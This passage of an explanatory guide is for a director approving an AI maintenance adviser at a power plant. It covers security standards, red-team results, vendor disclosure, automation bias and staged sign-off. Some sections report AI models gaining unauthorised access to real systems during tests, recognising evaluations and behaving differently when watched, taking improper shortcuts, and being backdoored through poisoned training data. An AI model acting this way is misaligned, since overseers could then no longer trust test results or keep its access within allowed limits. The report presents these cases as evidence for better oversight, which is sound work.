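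| NIST's control overlays | Whether specific controls are in place and adapted to AI | Does each person and program have its own identity and only the rights it needs? | Outline from January 2026; no full draft listed |
| US defence department's tailoring guide | Whether controls address the threats at each stage of the system's life | Has a scan found a high or critical weakness in the systems that hold the readings? | Version 2, July 2025; guidance for the department's own systems |
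| ETSI's baseline standard | Whether developers, operators and data custodians carry out their duties | Have the developer and operator secured the data and the training pipeline? | Published in 2025 as TS 104 223, then adopted as European Standard EN 304 223 |

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest scope, covering the security of AI systems, the use of AI in defence and protection against AI-enabled attacks. Its intended uses include power grids that balance loads with AI, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*. The draft gives each outcome a priority from 1 to 3, but after more than 1,400 comments NIST would rather drop the ratings, partly because priorities differ between sectors. NIST's *Discussion Essay*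 (2026) also proposes to replace the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which readers found ambiguous. The phrase means that AI adds nothing new to the outcome, but an assessor still has to check that the company's usual practices cover the AI system.

NIST planned to release a fuller draft in 2026. Its page for the project, now called *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments".

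The overlays are more useful for checking a particular system. They adapt NIST's general catalogue of security controls to AI, and predictive maintenance is the first use case in the January outline. Six of its 11 worked examples go beyond NIST's baseline for moderate-impact systems. They include threat modelling, protection against theft of the model and detection of commands hidden in incoming data. But the outline assumes that the AI system itself is moderate-impact. US federal rules put a system in the high-impact category if a security failure could be expected to cause loss of life, so the load-changing version might need a stricter baseline.

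NIST intended to publish the first full drafts by June 2026 and finish the series in 2027. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* page, last updated in October, lists nothing newer than the January outline. NIST also plans separate overlays for single agents and groups of agents.

In its tailoring guide, the US defence department (DoD, 2025) matches threats to controls at each stage from design to monitoring. The threats include poisoned datasets, compromised hardware and vulnerable cloud services. The department expects confidentiality and integrity to be the main concerns for many AI systems, so a power company would have to give more weight to availability than the guide does. The guide leaves performance standards to other documents.

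ETSI, a European standards body, based its standard on a UK government code of practice. The standard sets out 13 principles, from staff awareness of AI threats to the secure disposal of data and models. It is the only one of the four that is a finished standard open to any company, though it isn't specific to industrial plants.

A company that needs to decide now could combine ETSI's standard with IEC 62443 for the plant network, and use NIST's outline to check for gaps. Requiring all four sets would mostly produce duplicate paperwork. The director can't use any of them to determine whether the adviser is secure enough, because all four leave that judgement to the organisation.

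### What red-team results prove

A red team exercise starts with a goal, such as making the adviser miss a worn bearing, and the team may use any route within agreed rules, whereas a penetration test targets one system. Success proves that a route exists, but failure shows only that this team didn't find one in the time it had.

The number of attacks that fail in testing can't be used to calculate the system's failure rate under real attack. The formula for safety trials works only if the trials are independent and represent real use, whereas attackers learn from each attempt and may know something the testers didn't. The director should therefore ask how long the testers had, what access they started with and whether they used current AI tools, since attackers will use them.

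Testing on a live plant can be dangerous, because even a routine scan can crash an old controller. CISA recommends starting on infrastructure built for testing and moving to more realistic systems later. A test system may lack weaknesses that exist in the real plant, such as a forgotten modem or a shared password, so someone also has to compare the two.

Suppose a red team gets a contractor's login and ten days on a copy of the adviser's network. The team can't reach the generator's controllers, but it alters five readings, and the automatic comparison with the trip's sensor detects four of them. The director can conclude that the contractor's login still gives too much access and that the comparison can fail, but not that the comparison detects 80% of altered readings. The designer should fix both problems and ask the team to try again.

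A design review can't replace this kind of test. The network that OpenAI's models broke into had already gone through threat modelling and a security design review, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). But a successful attack on a simulated network may overstate the danger to a real one. AISI has acknowledged that its simulations lack active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alarms.

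Irregular's separate evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The model averaged 100% on individual tasks in network attack and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only 52% on evasion, about the same as its predecessor. The low evasion score suggests monitoring is still worthwhile, even where a company can't remove every weakness. These results are weak evidence about future models, and GPT-6.2 Astra has already replaced the one Irregular tested.

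### Which weaknesses can remain?

The defence department requires teams to keep working on high or critical findings from security scans. If a team can't fix them before deployment, the authorizing official must either refuse the system or justify in writing the decision to approve it, including the residual risk. After any fix, the team has to retest the model, because a change to the underlying software could affect how the model works. NIST also warns that minor configuration changes can significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour.

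Standard severity ratings are a poor guide to physical harm. A "medium" weakness that lets someone edit readings could put the maintenance crew in more danger than a "critical" one on an isolated office printer. Attackers can also combine several minor weaknesses into a serious attack. The designer should therefore describe what each weakness would let an attacker do to the plant, both alone and combined with the others.

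An old list of weaknesses may also be badly incomplete. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, who blames the growing risk on vulnerabilities that organisations "have tolerated for far too long" and that attackers can now find and exploit on a huge scale. Major technology companies fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than 1,000 in one month. A plant that can install updates only during its annual shutdown will fall far behind. NIST proposes scanning for vulnerabilities when the system goes live, after significant changes to the model or data pipeline, and at intervals that depend on the risk.

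If the company can't patch a weakness in time, it can sometimes block the route to it. Suppose the adviser's server needs an update the provider hasn't tested yet. The company could disconnect the server from the internet and still receive readings through the diode. The director might accept that for 30 days, with monthly inspections in the meantime and a named engineer responsible for the update. The director shouldn't accept a permanent remote login for the provider with a shared password, because the company can remove it the same afternoon. If the designer says the adviser can't work without that login, the director should refuse approval.

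## What must the provider disclose, and how far can it be relied on?

An operator can check its own firewall rules, but the provider holds much of the other evidence about the generator adviser. The provider knows which machines the training records came from, whose software the product contains and what has gone wrong at other customers' sites. If the adviser misses a worn bearing, any resulting accident happens at the operator's plant, and the director who approved the system is accountable for it. CISA wants operators to agree with their suppliers in advance who is responsible for what, as companies already do with cloud services.

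The provider may also be able to change the adviser remotely, leaving the director with evidence about a version the plant no longer runs. The contract can require notice of each change and let the operator delay it long enough to test the new version and decide whether to approve it.

The company should also be able to detect a change that nobody announced. Each morning it could run the same 59 sets of past readings through the adviser and compare the scores with stored ones. A predictive model normally gives the same score for the same readings, apart from tiny rounding differences. If a new version scored only 5% of readings differently, there would be a 95% chance of at least one changed score among the 59 (1 − 0.95^59). This is harder with a language model, because its answers vary even when the model hasn't changed.

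Some companies may not know that they have bought AI. CISA reports that some OT devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work. A maintenance manager who orders a replacement vibration monitor could receive one with a model that filters the readings before anyone sees them.

### What to ask for

The table sets out what CISA and its partners tell operators to demand from vendors. The last two columns are illustrative.

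| Demand | What the director can check with it | An answer that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Details of every AI feature, written into the contract | Whether the hazard analysis covers each model in the product | "We use AI to improve performance" |
| A software bill of materials, which lists the product's components | Whether any component has a known weakness or no longer gets updates | A list without version numbers |
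| Where the AI models come from and where they are hosted | Whether the data-flow diagram is complete, and which countries' laws apply | "In the cloud" |
| Terms for the use, location, transmission, encryption and storage of data | Whether plant data could leave the company's control or end up in a model that other customers use | A right to use the data "to improve our services" |
| Notice of any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action | Whether the provider looks for such faults and has a way to warn customers | A promise to report security vulnerabilities only |
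| Operation on site, or without a constant connection to the vendor | Whether warnings continue if the link fails or the provider goes out of business | The product works offline until its licence check fails |
| Conditions for disabling AI features, under the operator's control | Whether the equipment still does its basic job with the AI off | Only the provider can switch it off, or each update switches it on again |

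The company can test some of these answers itself. On a copy of the system, an engineer could cut the connection for a month, or turn off the AI features and install an update to see whether they come back. Other answers depend on the provider's honesty because no test at the plant can check them, such as whether the provider has copied the readings into another customer's model.

The provider's location matters because, as CISA warns, a foreign government may be able to order the provider to act against its customers' interests. Encryption gives little protection against such an order if the provider holds the keys. For cloud products, the agencies also want contracts to cover access controls, incident response and audits. Without a right to audit, the director may be unable to check those of the provider's answers that engineers can't test.

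### What an AI bill of materials adds

An ordinary software bill of materials gives the name, supplier and version of each component and shows which components depend on others. When someone discovers a flaw in widely used software, a company can search its bills of materials the same day to see which of its products contain that software. According to CISA, the minimum contents are the same for AI software as for any other.

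But two copies of the adviser could contain identical software and behave differently, because a model's behaviour depends on its training. An AI bill of materials can therefore identify the model, any earlier model it was adapted from, and the datasets used to train and test it. It can also include a hash, a short code computed from the model file. If anyone alters the file, the hash changes. If the adviser runs on the company's own server, an engineer can recompute the hash and confirm that the installed model is the one the provider tested. The contents of these lists are not yet settled, and CISA refers operators to a G7 paper that discusses possible additions.

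In the generator example, the list might show that all the training records came from machines half the size of the company's. It might also show that the provider built its summary tool by training another firm's language model on maintenance notes. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes models that gave malicious advice on unrelated topics after being trained further to write insecure code. Maintenance notes are much more benign, but the director should still ask for tests of the adapted model rather than accept results for the original.

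A complete bill of materials can still miss a serious problem. Bengio and colleagues report that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can make a model give undesired outputs to particular prompts, and some research suggests that larger models don't require many more. A bill of materials could correctly name a dataset of millions of documents without showing that 250 of them are malicious. Another limitation is that the provider writes the list, and may not know what went into a model it licensed from someone else.

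### Which evidence deserves most trust?

The provider's own statement is the weakest evidence. If the provider claims in a brochure that the adviser "detects 95% of failures", the director doesn't know which failures, on which machines or how far ahead. The same figure is more reliable in a contract that defines it and sets a penalty, because the provider loses money if it is false, though compensation after an accident doesn't protect the maintenance crew.

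A management system certificate adds an outside check on the provider's organisation. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. It requires policies, assigned responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and a way to correct problems. A certificate shows that a certification body found these arrangements in place in the parts of the organisation that the certificate covers. It doesn't show that the adviser, which the certifier may never have examined, is accurate, safe or secure. One certified provider's product could miss 5% of failures and another's 40%.

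The director should ask for the certificate's scope, which may leave out the team that builds the adviser. The director should also ask for the statement of applicability, in which the provider lists the controls it uses and justifies any it has left out. A provider that follows the standard should already have a written risk assessment for the adviser, so the director can also ask to see that.

System cards and similar safety reports describe a particular model, so they are usually more informative than a management certificate, even though the developer writes them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) covers misuse for weapons, cybersecurity and safety testing by outsiders. These subjects matter to society, but a power company that wants the model to summarise warnings needs to know how often it would omit an urgent one. The developer's admissions are often the most useful parts. Anthropic's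 *Risk Report* (2026), for example, lists as a limitation that the company's models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

An outside audit is stronger if the auditor chooses the tests, can see internal records and is free to report bad results. Even preparing for outside scrutiny can expose mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. It had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 records, but the search missed some. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found those records in August while gathering files for METR, an outside evaluator, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

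Anthropic notified everyone affected and published an account of its mistake, which is more than many providers would do. Even so, the fourth incident went unreported for about seven months because the company didn't know about it. A director who has received no fault notices therefore can't conclude that the adviser has no faults. The contract could let an independent assessor inspect the provider's incident records once a year.

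A test the operator runs on its own data is the best evidence of whether the adviser works at this plant, because it involves the plant's sensors, machines and staff, and the provider can't tune the product to records it has never seen. But one company has few failures to test with and is unlikely to find a hidden backdoor. For some facts, such as who can read the stored data, an audit of the provider is better evidence than any test the operator could run.

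### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a predictive model such as the adviser, general-purpose language models and the agents built on them can often tell a test from real use, which makes the provider's behaviour tests harder to interpret. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that developers can't yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended.

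A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it would have anyway. Anthropic therefore used a stricter measure, which counts only cases where signs inside the model link its awareness of a test to a choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 met this measure, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. The post criticizes Anthropic for publishing little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. A director would need to know both the direction and the size of this effect to use the safety results.

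The effect can go in either direction. In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but improper shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, whose rate was 57% without it and 53% with it. The experiment took only a couple of days and tested one added sentence on one task, so the percentages are weak evidence of how the model behaves in general.

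In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite pattern. They compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and all six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially. A false explanation moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly.

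A director therefore can't correct a provider's score by taking off a fixed percentage. More realistic tests would help, but they are hard to build. In other work, AISI found that every model it tried could, when asked, reliably tell AISI's test scenarios from records of real use.

The operator has an advantage here because it can give the model real work. Suppose the operator is considering an agent that orders spare parts. For three months, the agent could handle real requests but only propose orders, while a planner decides whether to place them. The operator can then compare the agent's proposals with the provider's test results. The agent might still behave differently once it can place orders itself, so the spending cap and the limits on its access have to work even if it behaves badly. The director can also ask whether the provider measures the gap between tests and real use, as Hsu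 and Arnesen say OpenAI has begun to do.

### The auditors promised for the end of 2026

Independent audits of the largest AI models may become more common in the United States. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on 29 September 2026 to voluntary safety standards that include such audits. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. In December they agreed on dates for carrying out the accord.

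By 31 December 2026 each company is to set up its own safety team and appoint an outside auditor for its models. Each should also announce by then how it will introduce controls, including some to stop models from gaining access to computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* adds that the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date.

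Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the commitments are still voluntary and that no date is set for the auditors to finish their work. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the accord as "police yourselves". That may prove too harsh if the auditors get real access and publish what they find. But a power company also needs to know what the auditors will test, whether customers can read the results and what happens after a bad one, which the deadlines don't specify.

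Even a thorough audit would cover only the developer's model, but the operator usually buys a product that another firm has built around it. If that firm gives the model access to maintenance notes and email, it creates risks that the developer's auditor may never see. From January, a director could ask the provider for the auditor's name, the scope of the work and a summary of the findings. Until the auditor reports findings, its appointment is at most evidence of good intentions.

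### When the provider refuses

Providers often have good reasons to withhold information. A competitor could use details of the training data to copy the product, and an attacker can search a bill of materials for weaknesses as easily as a customer can. Failure records from other plants may fall under the same kind of confidentiality terms that this operator wants for its own readings. If a developer publishes its safety tests in full, later models may be trained on the answers.

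These are reasons to limit who sees the information, but they leave the director without evidence. The provider could show the documents to one named engineer under a confidentiality agreement, or let an independent assessor read them and report only the conclusions. It could also answer a narrower question, such as whether the training records included this type of generator at full load. A provider that refuses to answer even that question probably either doesn't know the answer or is protecting something other than a trade secret.

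If the provider still refuses, the director should consider why the information was needed. If nobody will say where the training records came from, the adviser may have unknown blind spots. The company could restrict the adviser to ranking maintenance jobs and keep the monthly inspections, so that a missed fault does little extra harm.

Isolation is a better answer when the doubt is about remote changes or the use of data. The company could run the adviser on its own server, send it readings through the data diode and allow no connection to the provider. This prevents unannounced updates and keeps the readings on site. It does nothing about a blind spot or backdoor already in the model, so the company may also need to restrict the adviser's use.

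Another product may be less capable but easier to check. For the summaries, the company could use an open-weight language model, which anyone can download and run. It stays the same until the company changes it. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones in late 2025, and summarising a list of warnings doesn't need the most advanced model. But the company would have to do its own testing and security updates, and the developers of open-weight models don't always disclose their training data either.

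The director should reject the product if the missing information is essential to safety and nothing else can make up for it. Suppose the provider of the load-changing version won't say where the model runs or who can alter it. A guard would block loads outside the safe range, but someone could still send a series of permitted commands that cut the power supply when customers need it most. Restricting this version to advice or isolating it would remove the function the company wanted to buy.

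A small water utility may have little chance of getting a large vendor to answer all these questions, and CISA's list gives it no legal right to the answers. Several utilities could ask the same questions in a joint tender, so that a vendor that refused would risk losing more business. They should ask before signing, because a provider has much less reason to negotiate once its product is installed and the old inspection schedule is gone.

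## What evidence shows that staff can supervise the system and work without it?

When tests leave a doubt or the provider won't answer a question, the designer may reply that there is "a human in the loop", meaning that a person checks what the AI does. The director needs evidence for this claim too. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that including a human in the loop is little evidence of who controls the system. In robotics, the loop was a real circuit through which a remote operator could monitor and reprogram a machine. A planner who receives a list of warnings from the generator adviser has no such circuit unless the company builds one.

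To prevent an accident, the person supervising the AI has to notice that it is wrong, understand the problem, have time to act and have the authority to override the system. A planner who spots a worn bearing at 2 a.m. but needs an absent manager's permission to stop the generator lacks that authority.

Several people may share the work of supervising the system. In a hospital example in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a radiologist can override one result, a committee can limit the AI to certain patients, and a clinical lead can suspend it. At the generator company, a planner could dismiss one warning, the maintenance manager could bring back inspections for one type of machine, and the director could switch the adviser off. The manager and director would need records from the whole fleet, because a planner who looks at one machine at a time may never see a pattern of misses.

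### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one in every 1,000 checks is on a machine with a developing fault. The adviser detects 95% of faults and raises a false alarm on 2% of healthy machines. The table shows the results of 100,000 checks.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing fault | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Healthy machine | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

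Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms, or about 4.5%, are real, because the 2% rate applies to far more machines than the 95% rate does.

A fleet with 60 faults a year would have 60,000 checks at this rate. The crew would get about 24 alarms a week, about one of them real. If the errors are independent, there is a 40% chance that any 20 alarms in a row are all false. A planner who has just opened 20 casings and found no fault will probably be slower to open the next. If planners ignore half of all alarms, the company acts on only 47.5% of faults, even though the adviser still detects 95% of them.

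The absence of an alarm has the opposite effect. The chance of a fault is then only about one in 20,000, so planners will nearly always be right to trust the adviser. That makes the five faults it misses harder to catch. The same planner could therefore give too little weight to alarms and too much to their absence.

The acceptance criterion should limit the number of alarms the crew has to handle and set a minimum share that must be real. The illustrative limit of two false alarms per generator in 12 months does both fairly well. Across 30 generators, it allows 60 false alarms a year, or about one per 1,000 checks, so nearly half of all alarms would be real. Meeting this limit would require the designer to cut the false-alarm rate from the 2% in the example to 0.1%. Requiring two checks in a row to agree might achieve that, but a loose sensor could easily be wrong both times.

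### How far people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite contrary evidence. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the AI didn't prompt them. A crew makes an error of commission if it replaces a sound bearing on the AI's advice, and an error of omission if it skips a needed inspection because the AI didn't call for one.

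Much of the experimental evidence comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

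The researchers made up the suggestions, and the 30% error rate in the second set is far higher than a company should accept. So the study shows how strongly wrong advice can influence people, but not how often this happens at work. It still suggests that a planner's errors, like a guard's, may not be independent of the AI's. If the adviser misses 5% of faults, a planner who independently misses 20% of those would let 1% of all faults through, but one who defers to the adviser and misses 80% of them would let 4% through.

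The effect was smaller in a radiography study. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compared participants' answers before and after they saw the AI's decision and a heatmap highlighting the image areas behind it. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, or by 9.6 points among students. On images that showed disease, the AI feedback lowered students' accuracy by 3.4 points overall. The effect may have been smaller partly because participants had to form their own opinion first. The adviser's designer could copy this by hiding each rating until the planner has entered a judgement.

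Telling staff to be careful may not be enough to make them catch an AI system's errors. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians, including experts, followed a system's wrong advice when reading chest X-rays, even after researchers had told them that the system was unreliable.

These results may not apply fully to a power station. A maintenance planner can usually take a second measurement and has days to do it, while a control-room operator may have only seconds. Air traffic control would be a closer comparison, but *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) notes that no system yet automates controllers' decisions, so there is no record of people supervising one in operation. The medical figures are a reason for the director to test the company's own staff.

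### Do explanations help?

An AI's explanations haven't reliably helped people catch its errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong. Teams given explanations were no more accurate than teams that saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

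Confidence scores can also mislead people. Rezaeian and Bayrak (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 28 healthcare professionals on breast cancer diagnosis. High scores raised their trust but led them to rely on the AI too much, which reduced their accuracy. Low scores made them slower and more cautious. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes a proposed assistant for power grids that alerts operators early when its confidence is low. These alerts could give operators time to prepare, but wouldn't warn them of errors the model makes with high confidence.

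An explanation that people can check, such as which bearing is vibrating more, may work better. Missed faults produce no warning to explain, so spot checks on machines rated healthy would probably help more with those.

### Testing the staff and the system together

The designer can test how well staff supervise the AI by planting errors in a simulator or in copies of past records. The table shows an example set of tests. The third applies to the version that changes the generator's load.

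| Condition | Test | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Planners assess 300 past cases over three months, 30 of them with a wrong rating | They catch at least 27 of the errors and accept at least 95% of the correct ratings |
| Understand | A planner gets a false "healthy" rating and a handheld sensor, with no help from the design team | The planner finds the suspect part and chooses the right procedure |
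| Have time | The simulated AI sends an unsafe load command without notice, on day and night shifts | Every crew reaches the safe state in less than half the time before damage would begin |
| Have authority | During an exercise, a manager presses a planner to keep a suspect generator running | The planner stops it, and the written procedure supports the decision |

The first test includes correct ratings because a planner who rejected every rating would catch all the planted errors. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording a clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. Keeping the same record for planners would show how often the adviser's output led them to correct a mistake and how often it led them to abandon a correct judgement.

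*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of people who watch for attacks on drones, measures how often people switch to the AI's answer when they start out wrong and the AI is right, and how often they keep their own answer when they start out right and the AI is wrong. If planners kept their correct answers in only four out of ten cases when the AI was wrong, the director would have little reason to count their review as a safeguard.

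Planted errors are more common than real ones, so staff may be more alert during the trial than in ordinary work. Spreading the errors over months reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. How much staff rely on the adviser can also change with experience. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study by Stevenson of judges in Kentucky, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their old habits. The company should therefore repeat the trial after staff have used the adviser for a while.

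Takeover tests should measure time from when the AI goes wrong, not from when the operator notices. CISA warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. As with late commands, the slowest takeover matters more than the average. If crews succeed in all 20 takeovers in a test, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The trials should also involve different crews, because 20 attempts by the best operator are weak evidence of how others would perform.

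Training records should show that each person has checked the AI's outputs against another sensor and practised what to do when the outputs are invalid. A list of who attended is weaker evidence. CISA also wants standard procedures for interventions and incidents. A good way to test a procedure is to see whether someone from another shift who didn't help to write it can follow it at night.

### How many plants could run by hand?

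The IT Nerd took the 15% figure for manual operation from the OT Cyber Coalition's report of 17 November 2026. The figure originally comes from the SANS Institute's *2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey*, published a week earlier. SANS surveyed 696 practitioners, according to *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026). It asked whether their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours without centralised control systems. In response, 15% said they were fully capable, 34% said they were partially capable and 40% didn't know.

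The 85% figure therefore describes what staff believe, not how many plants would fail. The large share who didn't know suggests that many had never seen a test. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 29% of organisations test their resilience plans at least once a year and 16% have never formally tested them. Seven vendors sponsored the survey, and several sell monitoring tools for industrial networks.

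Senior executives were more confident in a separate SANS survey. All who answered expected production to continue if an attacker fully compromised the company's office IT, and 62% expected to rely on manual controls for a time. The two surveys asked different questions, and SANS doesn't say how many executives took part. But a director who hears from another executive that the plant can run by hand should also ask the operators.

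An earlier SANS survey of water utilities had more favorable results. In it, 61% had tested and confirmed that they could operate manually (Parsons, 2025, *Critical Cybersecurity for Safer Water Management*). The finding as reported includes no 48-hour minimum, which may explain part of the difference. Running a pumping station by hand for three days is much harder than doing so for an afternoon, because the crew needs sleep and replacements.

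To test whether staff can manage without the AI, the company could cut off the planners' access to the adviser for a month without warning, while the design team keeps watching its output in case it detects something dangerous. The drill should show whether the crew restarts fixed inspections within one working day, finishes them on time and finds defects at about the old rate. For the load-changing version, operators could set the load by hand for several full shifts, first on a simulator and then when demand is low.

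The most experienced person should sit out at least one drill. In the 2026 survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two key people would delay their response to an incident or put it at severe risk. If only one engineer remembers how to judge a bearing by sound, the company loses that skill when the engineer retires. Planners could maintain their skills by assessing a few machines each month without the adviser.

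Frontline staff also need to help plan the drills, because a discussion around a table can't test whether a valve still turns. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025*, a SANS survey of 330 professionals (Christopher, 2025), found that organisations that included field technicians in exercises were nearly 1.7 times as likely to report strong readiness. This doesn't prove that the technicians made the difference, since better-run companies may be more likely to invite them.

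### When an automatic guard is the better check

Some engineers prefer an automatic guard to a person, and for fast decisions they are right. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls human approval of each decision the strongest but slowest form of oversight, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when people have too many decisions to approve. If the generator could overheat within seconds of a bad command, an approval step would either delay safe commands or become a formality. The generator's automatic trip reacts at once and isn't affected by fatigue or trust in the adviser.

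However, a guard responds only to the dangers its designers thought of. The trip can't detect the smell of burning insulation or a tool that a contractor has left inside the casing. In the 2026 SANS survey, human operators noticed 20% of the reported incidents and dedicated detection platforms picked up 38%. These were cyber incidents rather than mechanical faults, but they suggest that people still find problems in heavily instrumented plants.

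The company can divide the work between the guard and the planners according to how quickly someone must respond and how serious an error would be. The guard should enforce the hard limits on load and vibration, while planners judge warnings that leave days for a second measurement. For an agent that orders parts, a planner might approve each order above $5,000 and review the rest once a week. In the safety case, the designer should assume that planners will catch only the share of errors they caught in the trials. No single planner should be able to disable the trip.

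## How is the sign-off decision made and recorded?

The company can approve the generator adviser in stages, each of which exposes the plant to a little more risk than the last. The designer has to supply evidence at every stage. Before each stage begins, the director agrees a stopping rule that sets out what would pause or end the project. If the director first saw the system just before launch, the company would already have paid for it, and correcting a serious design flaw could cost as much as starting again.

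### From concept to full use

The middle of this sequence follows CISA's advice to move from test equipment to more realistic systems. The AI should go into the live plant only after sufficient testing on those systems, and then for further tests. The table adds earlier and later stages, and its details are illustrative.

| Stage | Evidence the designer must supply | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|
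| Concept | A list of hazards and a comparison with a fixed-limit vibration alarm | The simple alarm catches nearly as many faults, or the plant could not run without the adviser |
| Design | Acceptance criteria, a threat model, the provider's answers and an outline of the safety case | A serious hazard has no protection that works without the adviser |
| Test environment | Results on new records, penetration tests, failure tests and tests of the automatic trip | The adviser fails a safety or security criterion |
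| Shadow running: the adviser gets live readings, but planners do not see its warnings | A year of results from 30 generators, with monthly inspections continuing | It misses more than three of about 60 faults, exceeds the limit for false alarms or disturbs the control network |
| Limited use: warnings guide the inspections of one generator | Six months of records, the staff trials and a drill without the adviser | Planners miss too many planted errors or cannot restore monthly inspections within one working day |
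| Full use: warnings replace monthly inspections on all approved generators | Spot checks and continuous monitoring | Any of the triggers for withdrawing approval |

The director could let a representative sign off the first two stages, but should sign before shadow running, because that is when the adviser first connects to the live network. During the year of shadow running, planners shouldn't see the adviser's warnings, because they might look harder at the machines it flags, and then nobody could tell what the inspections would have found without it. An engineer from the design team should still watch the output and call the crew if a machine looks dangerous.

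Shadow running on one generator would reveal little about missed faults, because a machine that averages two faults a year has a 61% chance of developing none in three months.

The limit of three missed faults is a compromise. To show with 95% confidence that the adviser catches at least 90% of faults, the director could allow only one miss in 60. But an adviser that catches 95% of faults would fail that test about four times in five. If the director allows three misses, the same adviser would pass about two times in three, and a pass would show a detection rate of at least 87%. The director might accept this lower rate because the crew's safety depends mainly on the trip.

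The length of the test also has to stay fixed. Suppose the designer needs the adviser to detect 29 faults in a row and may restart the count after each miss. An adviser that catches only 90% of faults has a 5% chance of detecting all of the first 29 faults, but about a 19% chance of detecting 29 in a row at some point in 60 faults.

A stage can end without a clear pass or fail. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, divided the structural analysis of part of an aircraft's wing into 17 units of work and fixed the criteria for each in advance. An AI-written design program passed all 23 automatic checks. The calculated stresses looked favourable, but Tan did not count them as a pass because there was too little evidence that a finer calculation would give similar results. The question was left to an engineer's judgement. This is one example, and Tan doesn't claim it proves the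 structure safe. The same rule would suit the adviser. If only 12 faults occur during the year and the adviser catches all of them, the director should record "not enough evidence" and extend the stage.

Each approval also makes the next one harder to refuse, because the company has spent more money and more people expect the project to succeed. The company should therefore keep its inspectors until the system has been in full use for some time. Otherwise the director may approve the last stage only because no inspectors are left.

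### Who must be separate?

The decision involves the designer, the approving authority, an independent assessor who tests the designer's case, and a risk owner. The risk owner, here the station manager, runs the generator with the adviser installed and has to control the risk every day.

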